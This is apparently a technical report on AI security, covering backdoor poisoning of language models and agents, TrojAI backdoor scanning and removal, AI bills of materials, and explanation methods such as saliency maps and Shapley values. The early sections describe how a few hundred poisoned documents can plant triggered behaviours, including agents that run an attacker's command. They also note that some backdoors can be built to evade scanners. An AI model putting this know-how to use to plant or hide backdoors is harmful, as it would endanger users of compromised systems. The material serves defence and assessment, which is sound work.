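Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

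With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The researchers suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution of the poisoned text.

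Auditing a random sample of the training data would be nearly hopeless at this level of poisoning. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model was trained on about 155 million documents. An auditor would have to inspect about 1.9 million of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. At a minute each, that would take more than 15 years of full-time work. Software can check documents faster, but it also has to recognise the poison.

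The backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied made the model produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and they did not test whether it would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a product. In a related experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. The team, which included researchers from Berkeley, Illinois and Anthropic, trained three models on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choice when its input contained a trigger. One trigger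 was a rare string of symbols, and the other was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name.

The table shows the percentage of test prompts with the trigger for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

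The 92.7% figure counts an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts works. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce it. The average rate per attempt cannot be lower than that, but it could be much higher. Counting 32 attempts is reasonable for an attacker who can wait for many users to encounter the trigger, but it makes the figure hard to compare with the attack success rates for traffic signs, where each image gets one answer.

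On one set of ordinary prompts, the poisoned models never produced the command, and on another they did so in at most 0.06% of samples. Their scores on ordinary tasks were close to those of clean models. At 4 billion parameters, for example, the average after the first stage of training was 58.5% for the poisoned models and 58.3% for the clean one. BadNets reported the same pattern in a very different kind of model. The ordinary file path is the more worrying trigger because the victim's own request supplies it, so the attacker doesn't have to.

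The two studies seem to disagree about how much poisoned text a backdoor needs. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 0.0005% of the text, or 2,500 documents, the largest model's success rate with the rare string fell from 20.0% to 1.4% (both figures come from single training runs, so the first differs from the table). Those 2,500 documents contain about as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 longer ones. So a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a simple behaviour in a raw model, but a more complex behaviour that has to survive later training seems to need far more. Differences in triggers and tasks could also explain part of the gap.

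Research suggests that an outsider could get that much text into a training set. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines public discussion sections on websites. It estimates how much malicious content would survive developers' web-text filters and concludes that attacks by this route are feasible.

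A low percentage of untrusted data is therefore a poor reason for confidence, although this evidence doesn't prove that 250 pictures could plant a backdoor in an image classifier. An assessor should ask how many images an outsider could have contributed, as well as what share of the total they make up.

### Bills of materials for AI

The software industry already uses bills of materials, which list the components of a program. If researchers find a flaw in a component, a company can look up which of its products use that component. Several governments now want the same for AI. BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out the concept, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed with a detailed list of minimum elements.

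The list has seven groups, covering the document, the system, its models, its data sets, its infrastructure, its security and its performance. Several entries correspond to the points where backdoors can get in. For each model, the supplier should give a hash of the weights and name the producer and any earlier model it was trained from. For each data set, the supplier should give a hash, state the origin, and describe how the data was collected, cleaned and labelled.

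The entry on earlier models may be the most useful for a classifier, since almost half of the practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues take a model from a third party and train it further. If someone discovers a backdoor in a popular pretrained network, buyers of classifiers need to know whether theirs was built from that network. France's cyber security agency, ANSSI, likewise expects an SBOM to speed up responses to vulnerabilities and breaches (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

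A bill of materials contains only its writer's claims, and the G7 group allows suppliers to write their own. The signature shows who wrote it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents are true. A writer who has no access to a model file may give its hash as "unknown". The elements are voluntary, and the group says that a bill of materials "by itself is not sufficient" and has to be connected to other security tools. Some of those tools are still at an early stage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) describes efforts within OWASP, a software security community, to explore open-source tools for producing AI bills of materials.

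A more basic objection is that few organisations can vet public data in the quantities developers now use. A bill of materials can correctly state that a data set came from a web crawl even if nobody has examined its hundreds of millions of items. JD Supra's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance*, a summary of official advice on AI data security, calls such data sets "especially difficult to audit or govern". Herpig cites a 2020 survey in which 25 of 28 organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. That survey was small, is now old, and did not ask specifically about vetting data, so it supports the objection only loosely, and the arithmetic of sample audits is better evidence.

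As a partial substitute for inspecting everything, developers can judge the reliability of web data by how often it appears on other pages, according to Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre*, which summarises the same official guidance. This may work against a single altered page, but it would probably work less well against someone who posts the same material in many discussion sections, the kind of attack Graf and colleagues studied.

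The objection applies at most to part of the example classifier's training data. Its maker could photograph signs from its own cars, have two people label each picture independently, and keep hashes of every file, since a hundred thousand images is a manageable number. But if the maker starts from a network that someone else trained on pictures from the web, it cannot vet those pictures, and its records cover only the last stage of training. It could train from scratch on its own images, which would probably make the classifier less accurate, or choose a pretrained network from a publisher that documents its data. Otherwise it has to rely on scanning the finished model.

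## Scanning a finished model for backdoors and removing them

A buyer who cannot trace a classifier's weights to a trusted source can still search the finished model for a backdoor. The best evidence on how well this works comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor.) Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report.

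### How TrojAI tested scanners

The organisers assumed a buyer who has the finished model but no control over its training and little or no access to the training data. Their test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with a backdoor. The models ranged in size from malware detectors with a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters, with image classifiers, object detectors and agents that learn by trial and error in between.

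The models came in 27 sets, dated from June 2020 to December 2024, for successive rounds of a contest. In a typical round, research teams received some models and were told which ones had backdoors. Each team built a scanner and sent it to the US standards institute NIST, which ran it without a network connection on a hidden test set. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard that outside researchers could also enter. A team could submit about every 12 hours and adjust its scanner to the scores, so in many rounds NIST held back another set of models to check for overfitting.

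Several image rounds used models much like the example classifier. The test team pasted traffic signs onto street scenes and used either coloured polygons or a colour filter over the whole picture as triggers. Some triggers worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour, and a single model could have up to four triggers.

The team also tried to make the clean models accurate and reasonably robust, because scanners kept flagging ordinary errors as backdoors. A buyer's models have not gone through this process, so false alarms are probably more common in practice than in the contest.

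The main metric eventually became the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect scanner gets 1.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in the parameters, without running the model on any images. The scanner computes summary figures for each layer, such as the largest and smallest weight, the mean, the spread, and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. The scanner's builder computes these figures for many models known to be clean or backdoored and trains an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart. The buyer then computes the same figures for the new model, and the classifier turns them into a suspicion score.

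One version of the scan needs only the last layer, where each class has its own row of weights. If a trigger makes the network classify every kind of sign as a speed limit, the "speed limit" class must score highest for a far wider range of features than any other class. In most common networks, the features entering this layer are never negative, so the row for that class ends up with unusually large positive weights. The scanner adds up each row and runs a statistical test for a single outlier. This reasoning does not apply well to a trigger that affects only stop signs.

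Another version subtracts the weights of a reference model and looks for a pattern in the differences. This works best when all the models started from the same pretrained network, because the differences then contain only what later training changed. But if the pretrained network already had the backdoor, the subtraction may remove the evidence.

Networks trained from scratch are harder to compare because the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary, so the weight in a given position plays a different role in each network. Sorting each layer's weights by size solves this but discards their positions. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90 on German traffic-sign classifiers trained from scratch, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 on one type of network from TrojAI's September 2022 image round.

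Weight analysis is usually fast. One team's scanner finished each of several malware and trial-and-error rounds in 9 to 17 minutes, but took 34 hours on an object detection round. Its main weakness is large models, because in a network with far more parameters than its task requires, a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes that are hard to distinguish from normal variation. The scanner also needs a collection of similar models to learn from, and it returns only a score, not a trigger the buyer could check.

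### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion searches for the trigger itself. The best-known early method is Neural Cleanse (2019), which reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and then compares the results. For a class t, the search takes some clean images x and looks for a mask m, which marks the pixels to cover, and a pattern p to put there:

minimise over m and p: Σ L(F((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ × (size of m)

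The first term is small when the covered images all get the label t. The second, weighted by λ, penalises large masks. A mask that works exists for every class, since the network will label any photograph "speed limit" if a big enough picture of a speed limit sign covers it. But if someone has trained the network to answer "speed limit" whenever it sees a small yellow square, the search can find a much smaller mask for that class. The scanner flags the model when one class needs a far smaller mask than the others.

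This takes one search per class, so 40 searches if the example classifier had 40 classes. A trigger that turns only stop signs into speed limits may require a search for every ordered pair of classes, or 1,560. The problem is worse for object detectors, which mark many boxes in each picture. In one TrojAI round with a limit of 10 minutes per model, several existing scanners would have taken 50 hours on average.

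Teams from Purdue and the University of Massachusetts cut scanning time by not finishing every search. Their K-Arm method works on one class at a time, usually one whose mask is small or shrinking fast. Some randomness in the choice keeps it from dropping the right class after a slow start. K-Arm reduced scanning time by 62–99% compared with well-known earlier methods. A related scanner for object detectors took only a few hundred seconds per model.

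Inversion assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. A colour filter changes every pixel, so a search for a small patch can miss it. Several triggers for the same class can also disrupt the search. Programme researchers also showed that an attacker can design a backdoor that gradient-based searches fail to find.

### Scores by round

The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each family of scanner. A dash means their main results contain no score for that family.

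| Round | Models in hidden test set | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | – | 0.91 |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 144 | – | 0.91 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 288 | – | 0.92 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | – | 0.93 |
| Sentiment of texts, March 2021 | 504 | – | 0.95 |
| Three language tasks, January 2022 | 420 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
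| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Malware in PDF files, December 2022 | 120 | 0.99 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | – | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Its scores are steadier than those of weight analysis, which did extremely well on small malware detectors and in the September 2022 image round, where most of the models started from pretrained networks, but badly in the second object detection round, which mixed several data sets and network designs. One weight-based method scored 0.96 in the previous object detection round but 0.52 in this one, hardly better than guessing.

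The perfect score for language models comes from tests on 12 models. A scanner that is wrong about one model in five would get all 12 right about 7% of the time. The triggers were also unusually easy to find, because the models tended to complete the trigger phrase when given its first word.

A scanner with an AUC of 0.92 still makes many errors. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, it can catch 84% of the backdoored models while wrongly flagging 16% of the clean ones. Catching more backdoored models would mean wrongly flagging more clean ones.

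Scanners also tended to do worse outside the round they were built for. The test team took scanners from three image rounds and ran each on the models from the other two. Most lost much of their accuracy even though the task was the same, but one group's later scanners did better. A buyer's model always comes from outside these rounds, so before relying on a scanner, an assessor should ask for its results on models of the same design, trained in the same way.

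### Scanners for harder conditions

Buyers often have less to work with than the TrojAI teams had. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer who has a single model and a few clean images, can run the model but not look inside it, and must check it for a backdoor before putting it into use. Of the 23 earlier approaches the paper compares, only two work under all these restrictions, and both look only for patch triggers.

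The scanner built by Popovic and colleagues starts with a random trigger of a known type, such as a patch, a colour filter or a slight warping of the image. It applies the trigger to clean images and measures how close the model comes to giving them the target label. Then it changes the trigger slightly and measures again. It keeps improvements, and early in the search it often keeps changes for the worse too, to avoid getting stuck. They report almost perfect detection across a wide range of attacks, but the search can find only the types of trigger that the developer has thought to include.

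Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, found that earlier scanners also do much worse when the backdoored classifier has gone through adversarial training. This matters for traffic-sign classifiers because a buyer worried about stickers on signs might ask for adversarial training.

Mirzaei and colleagues test a model with images that belong to none of its classes, such as heavily distorted photographs. For each image, they compute a small change that makes the model as confident as possible and record the increase in the highest class probability. The average increase is the model's suspicion score. They expect a backdoor to leave "blind spots", where the model treats unfamiliar images as familiar, so its confidence is easier to raise. They report an accuracy of 79.4% without any of the model's training data and 90.7% with a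 small clean sample.

Work published since the TrojAI report has mostly moved to newer kinds of model. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) covers classifiers adapted from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It assumes that a dishonest service adapts the model and a security firm checks it using the weights and about 1,000 unlabelled images from elsewhere. The firm searches for a trigger class by class, much as in Neural Cleanse, but limits how far each pixel may change instead of penalising the size of a patch.

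*CSO-LLM* (2026) applies inversion to language models that classify text. Several older methods recovered a one-word trigger on some combinations of model and data but not on others. They fell furthest behind the paper's method when the trigger was the phrase "Tell me seriously".

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to read a language model's trigger from its weights without running the model. The paper also cites a weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. This agrees with TrojAI's experience that model size is a problem. Size is less of a worry for a sign classifier, which usually has far fewer parameters.

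### Natural trojans

A scanner can also find a trigger that nobody planted, because a classifier can learn an accidental pattern such as the "@yieldphoto" tag. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans. They imagine a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate soccer fields with schools. A military could then disguise a base as a school by building a soccer field on it.

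The weights do not show whether anyone intended such a rule. Planted and natural triggers both appear to the scanner as small patterns that change the label, and an attacker can use either. Some of the programme's researchers therefore preferred the term "natural vulnerability", since "trojan" implies intent.

The programme tested image classifiers for these weaknesses in two ways. The first used traffic-sign classifiers from the September 2022 round. Researchers computed patches of several sizes, in several positions, that would make each model misread a sign, and made five attempts per model. The small patches covered 5–15% of the sign, as the real triggers did.

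On backdoored models, the search often rediscovered the planted trigger. Among highly successful small patches applied to a class with a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong label as that trigger. Outside these cases, patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models. The content of the patch mattered, since small patches of random noise almost never fooled a model on more than 10% of images.

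The researchers concluded that natural weaknesses exist and can be serious, but are milder than planted triggers, which the test team had designed to work almost every time. They also found no sign that these weaknesses had distorted the contest's scores. The findings are less reassuring about classifiers in general, because the contest's training images showed signs pasted at random onto street scenes, which leaves little room for accidental patterns. Photographs collected from the web contain many more such patterns.

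The second test did use real photographs. Researchers trained a classifier on over a million satellite images in about 60 categories and checked whether its error rate for a category depended on irrelevant circumstances, such as the time of day. They compared the error rates p and p′ of two groups of n and n′ images with a standard statistic:

z = (p − p′) / √( p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′) )

Here p\* is the error rate of both groups combined. A z above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to be due to chance. For military facilities, comparing the error rate on images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning with the rate on the rest gave a z of −14.3.

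The researchers tried many time windows and kept the most extreme result, which inflates z, but hardly enough to explain a value of 14. A more serious concern is that the hour itself may not cause the difference, because satellites may photograph particular regions at particular times. A changed error rate also gives an attacker much less control than a trigger that produces a label of their choice. The test is good evidence that irrelevant circumstances are correlated with errors, but weaker evidence that an attacker could exploit them.

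The test team also looked at clean models that at least half of the teams' best scanners had wrongly flagged as backdoored. These made up 4–14% of the clean models in most rounds. They had usually received stronger adversarial training than the other clean models, though not in every round. Nobody established that they contained natural trojans.

Ex-Ray, another method from the Purdue group, is one way to tell the two apart. Suppose a classifier recognises two people who differ only in their noses. Any patch that turns one into the other by changing the nose exploits a real difference between the classes. Ex-Ray identifies the internal features that distinguish two classes and compares them with the features that the suspected trigger changes. If the two sets largely overlap, it treats the trigger as natural. Adding this step raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

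Popovic and colleagues instead count any highly successful trigger as a vulnerability, whether deliberate or accidental. This rule is more sensible for deciding whether to deploy a model, because a driver is in equal danger either way. Whether the trigger was deliberate matters when the buyer has to decide whether to trust the supplier again.

### What a scan result means

Suppose a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, and that 1 in 100 models on the market has a backdoor. Of 10,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and 9,900 are clean.

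| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,080 flagged models, 90 (about 8%) have a backdoor, compared with 10 of the 8,920 that pass (about 0.1%). The example classifier is therefore probably clean even if it fails the scan.

In the TrojAI test sets, where about half of the models had backdoors, a flag from the same scanner would have been right 90% of the time. Contest results therefore overstate how reliable a flag is in ordinary use. Under the bell-curve assumption, the invented scanner's AUC would be about 0.965, higher than the best trigger inversion score in any of the image classification rounds.

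Nobody knows what share of models are backdoored. If it is 1 in 10,000, a flagged model has about a 0.1% chance of being backdoored. If it is 1 in 100, the scanner would have to flag fewer than 1% of clean models, while still catching 90% of backdoored ones, for a flagged model to have an even chance of being backdoored.

A second scanner helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. A second flag would then raise the chance that the model has a backdoor from 8% to 45%. But both scanners may well flag a clean model that has a natural trojan, so the real figure is probably lower. If the scanner has reconstructed a trigger, the buyer can learn more by printing it, sticking it on real signs and photographing them. If the model misreads the signs in the photographs, that would confirm a dangerous weakness, but it wouldn't show who caused it.

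The 0.1% figure holds only if the attacker used a kind of backdoor that the scanner caught 90% of the time in tests. If the attacker chose a trigger that the scanner catches only 20% of the time, a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor only from 1% to 0.9%. Some researchers have proved that certain backdoors cannot be detected.

### Removing a backdoor

An owner who suspects a backdoor can try to keep the trigger from reaching the model, or change the model so that it no longer responds. TrojAI added contests for such methods in its later years, because discarding a model that was expensive to train is often impractical. It scored them by fidelity:

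fidelity = (attack success rate before − after) / (attack success rate before) × (clean accuracy after) / (clean accuracy before)

Suppose the example classifier has a backdoor that works 95% of the time. A repair that cuts this to 5% and lowers clean accuracy from 98% to 94% has a fidelity of about 0.91. A repair that removes the backdoor entirely but lowers clean accuracy to 89% has about the same fidelity, but it leaves the classifier misreading 1,100 test images, compared with 600 after the first repair. Buyers should therefore ask for the backdoor's remaining success rate and the clean accuracy, not just the fidelity.

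Filtering methods work on the inputs. The simplest blur each image slightly to weaken triggers, many of which have sharp edges and fine detail. Blurring also makes the traffic sign itself less clear, and it would do little against a trigger that changes the colours of the whole image. Other methods compare the network's internal response to an image with its responses to known clean images, and leave the image unclassified if the difference is too large. A self-driving car then gets no label for that sign and needs another way to decide what to do.

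Pruning removes units that are inactive on ordinary images. The units serving a backdoor are often among them, so pruning should remove the backdoor with little harm to the network's ordinary performance. In practice, the backdoor units are seldom fully separate from those used for ordinary images, and owners usually train the network further after pruning.

Fine-tuning continues training on clean images, which may make the network forget the trigger. In the BadNets experiments, retraining on Swedish signs weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. A more drastic version, called selective amnesia, first trains the network on randomly labelled images until it forgets both the task and the trigger, then retrains it on the task with a small set of correctly labelled images. The network loses accuracy to the extent that it fails to relearn the task, so the loss depends on whether there are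 enough good images.

If the owner has found the trigger by trigger inversion, they can repair the model against it specifically. In one team's tests on language classifiers, this reduced the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

The table compares three methods on TrojAI's 2024 image contest, which had 24 test models. The first three columns are percentages.

| Method | Attack success rate afterwards | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
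|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 24 | 71 | 51 | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20 | 84 | 91 | 0.79 |
| Correcting the internal response | 7 | 96 | 98 | 0.94 |

(For the last method, Reese and colleagues give a fidelity of 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. The lower figure fits the other columns.)

Pruning did much worse than its fidelity suggests. For a clean model, the contest counted the backdoor as fully removed and scored only the remaining accuracy. If half of the models were clean, as in most TrojAI sets, leaving every model unchanged would have scored about 0.5. Pruning scored 0.52, and it reduced the accuracy of the clean models to only 51%. Since most flagged models are clean in the base-rate example, an owner who prunes every flagged model would mostly ruin clean ones.

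The best method replaces the network's internal response to a suspicious image with a corrected one, so the car still gets a label for the image. It was trained on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, and given 300 clean reference images, a collection few buyers have. In a separate test, the attack success rate was 18% with reference images from the same domain and 29% with images from elsewhere, and clean accuracy fell from about 97% to 91%.

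Even with this method, the model still assigned the attacker's label to some triggered images. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem and warn that defenders "cannot be certain that the model is completely clean" after a repair. Some researchers have adapted randomized smoothing to backdoors to get guarantees, but methods that provably remove a backdoor remain a goal for future work.

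Repair is also harder to justify for a sign classifier than for a large language model, because a car maker with a hundred thousand images of its own can train a replacement for far less than a language model costs. If a scan reveals a working trigger, the car maker should normally train a new classifier, either from scratch or from different pretrained weights. It should use an input filter only as a stopgap for cars already on the road.

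## Judging whether a classifier's decisions can be explained

A buyer who has traced a classifier's origins and scanned it for backdoors may still want to know why it labels a particular sign as it does. "Transparency" has no generally accepted definition, so a supplier who promises it could mean documents about the system, a model simple enough for people to understand, or a program that explains individual decisions. The assessor should find out which the supplier is offering, because a supplier with excellent documents may still be unable to explain why the model misread a stop sign.

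### Documents, readable models and post-hoc explanations

BSI's *White paper Transparency of AI Systems* (2024) defines transparency as providing information about an AI system's entire life cycle and its "ecosystem", so that everyone concerned can assess the system against their own needs. In a shorter version of the paper, *Transparency of AI Systems*, Müller, Lazar and Heck explain that the life cycle runs from planning to decommissioning, and that the ecosystem includes the provider, the development process and the supply chain. Providers should describe the system's limits as well as its abilities.

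Disclosure also has dangers. Details of a system's architecture or a frank list of its weaknesses can help attackers. Some providers may also call an opaque system transparent to sell it, which Müller and colleagues call "pseudo-transparency". They suggest an official label with verifiable criteria, and recommend disclosing to each group what it needs and no more. An assessor should therefore expect to see more than the public does.

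A person can follow a readable model's whole calculation from input to label, as with a short list of if-then rules. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that accounts for a trained classifier's decisions without changing the classifier. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, find it ironic that the usual remedy for a complex model is a second complex layer on top of it. They list at least five purposes for explanations: winning acceptance for a system, justifying single decisions, revealing errors, improving the model and helping people learn. These purposes can conflict, for example when an explanation persuades people to accept a faulty model without revealing its errors.

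### The Clever Hans study

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), careful examination showed that it relied on its questioners' subtle facial expressions and could not answer when it did not see their faces. Researchers now use the name for models that get the right answer from the wrong cue.

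In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a deep network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model. Both were trained to classify images on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs, and both were very accurate on the test set. The researchers computed heat maps, which mark the parts of a picture that contributed most to the label. On some horse pictures, the deep network's map marked the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map marked the lower left corner, where a tag named the photograph's source.

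About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. To confirm the suspicion, the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures. This greatly weakened the older classifier's response but barely changed the deep network's. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's label changed from car to horse. The accuracy test did not reveal the older classifier's reliance on the tag because the test pictures had the same tags.

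The deep network relied on a different shortcut, not the tag. The network accepts only square pictures, so the software adds padding at the borders, and for aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use the padding as a sign of an aeroplane, and changing it strongly affected the output.

The researchers missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. They found it with their method SpRAy, which computes heat maps for many pictures of one class and groups the similar ones, so that a person only has to look at the groups. For the older classifier and the class "horse", it found four groups. In one group, the maps marked a horse and rider, and in another, hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The other two marked the source tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures.

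Such shortcuts are common. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review covering many fields, mentions medical models that use hospital identifiers and scanner properties.

### Is opacity a harm in itself?

Lapuschkin and colleagues want explanations mainly so that people can judge whether a model's strategy will work outside the test set. If that is their only purpose, opacity does harm only by hiding other faults, and better tests can make up for it. On this view, if a classifier were proven to read every sign correctly, its decisions would not need to be explained.

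The opposing view is that people are entitled to reasons for decisions that affect them, even correct ones. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), written by the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Centre for an Austrian ministry, discusses the legal, social and ethical foundations of a right to an explanation of individual decisions. European law now partly recognises this right. Someone who is refused a loan without a reason cannot contest the refusal or work out what to change. Müller and colleagues likewise want transparency to strengthen people's autonomy and help third parties assert their rights after suffering damage.

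A right to an explanation is of little use, however, if the explanation is false. Martens and colleagues give the example of a bank that cites "employment stability" to a rejected applicant, a factor its model does not use. The applicant might then stay in a bad job without improving their chances, and would have been better off with no explanation. So even someone who thinks opacity is wrong in itself needs explanations that are faithful to the model.

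Which view fits better depends on what the classifier decides. For models that sort people, such as a credit model or a face recognition system that checks benefit claims, opacity can plausibly be a wrong in itself. For the example classifier, which reads road signs, opacity matters mostly because it hides faults. A driver has no comparable interest in why the car read a sign as a stop sign, as long as it was one. After a crash, the people injured do need to know whether to blame the car maker, a supplier or someone who put a sticker on the sign, but by then something has already gone wrong.

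### Saliency maps

A saliency map gives every pixel of a picture a score for its importance to the label. (Heat maps like those in the Clever Hans study are of this kind.) The simplest version is the gradient. If S(x) is the classifier's score for a class on the picture x, the map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

A pixel gets a large value if changing it slightly would change the score a lot. Most white-box attacks use the same quantity.

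The gradient can be zero even for the feature that matters most. Suppose a stop-sign score depends only on the amount of red r in the picture. It rises from 0 to 1 as r goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 1. At r = 0.8 the gradient is zero because slightly more or less red doesn't change the score, even though the score is entirely due to red.

Integrated gradients solve this problem by averaging the gradient over a series of pictures, from a baseline x̄ such as a black image up to the real one:

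IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

In the example, the slope is 2 for the first 62.5% of the way and 0 afterwards, so it averages 1.25. Multiplying this by the 0.8 change in red gives 1, the whole score. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method Lapuschkin and colleagues used, also divides the whole score among the pixels, but does so by passing it backwards through the network one layer at a time.

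### Shapley values

Another way to divide a score comes from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a fair way to share the proceeds of joint work. Participants join one at a time, and each gets credit for the amount they add, averaged over all possible orders of joining. In a classifier, the picture's features take the place of the participants.

Suppose the example classifier gives a picture a stop-sign score of 0.1 when the sign's shape and colour are both hidden, 0.6 when only the shape is visible, 0.3 when only the colour is visible and 0.9 when both are visible.

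| Order | Shape adds | Colour adds |
|---|---|---|
| Shape first | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Colour first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The two values sum to 0.8, the total change from 0.1 to 0.9. Separately, the shape adds 0.5 and the colour adds 0.2, which makes 0.7. The remaining 0.1 appears only when both are present, and the method splits it equally between them.

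For n features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here v(S) is the score when only the features in the set S are visible, and the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

The number of sets of features doubles with each added feature. Two features require four runs of the classifier, and a picture divided into 20 regions requires about a million, so people use approximations such as SHAP, many of which rely on random samples. Martens and colleagues warn that running SHAP twice on the same model and data with different random seeds can produce different lists of important features.

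The user also has to decide how to hide a feature. If blurring the sign instead of covering it raised the score for the picture with neither feature from 0.1 to 0.2 and left the other three scores unchanged, the Shapley values would be 0.5 for shape and 0.2 for colour. Neither set of values is wrong, because they compare the picture with different alternatives. An assessor who receives Shapley values should therefore ask what the maker put in place of the missing features.

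### Sanity checks with random weights

A saliency map that looks sensible may depend little on the model. For example, a simple edge detector uses no information from any classifier, but it outlines the bird in a photograph, and a viewer could easily conclude that the classifier recognised the bird by its outline.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test of whether a saliency map explains what a network learned. They computed a map for a trained network, then replaced the network's weights with random ones layer by layer, starting from the output, and recomputed the map each time until no learned weights were left. A map that hardly changes cannot be explaining what the network learned. The table gives the results for six methods.

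| Method | How it works | Result with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a slight change in each pixel | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Gradient for the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map | Map changes |
| Gradient × input | Gradient times the pixel's value | Outline of the object stays, signs change |
| Integrated gradients | Average gradient on the way from a baseline | Outline of the object stays, signs change |
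| Guided backpropagation | Gradient without the negative values at each ReLU | Hardly any change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Product of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM | Hardly any change |

Another test used a network trained on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant, and an analyst could also have mistaken the maps from integrated gradients for real explanations.

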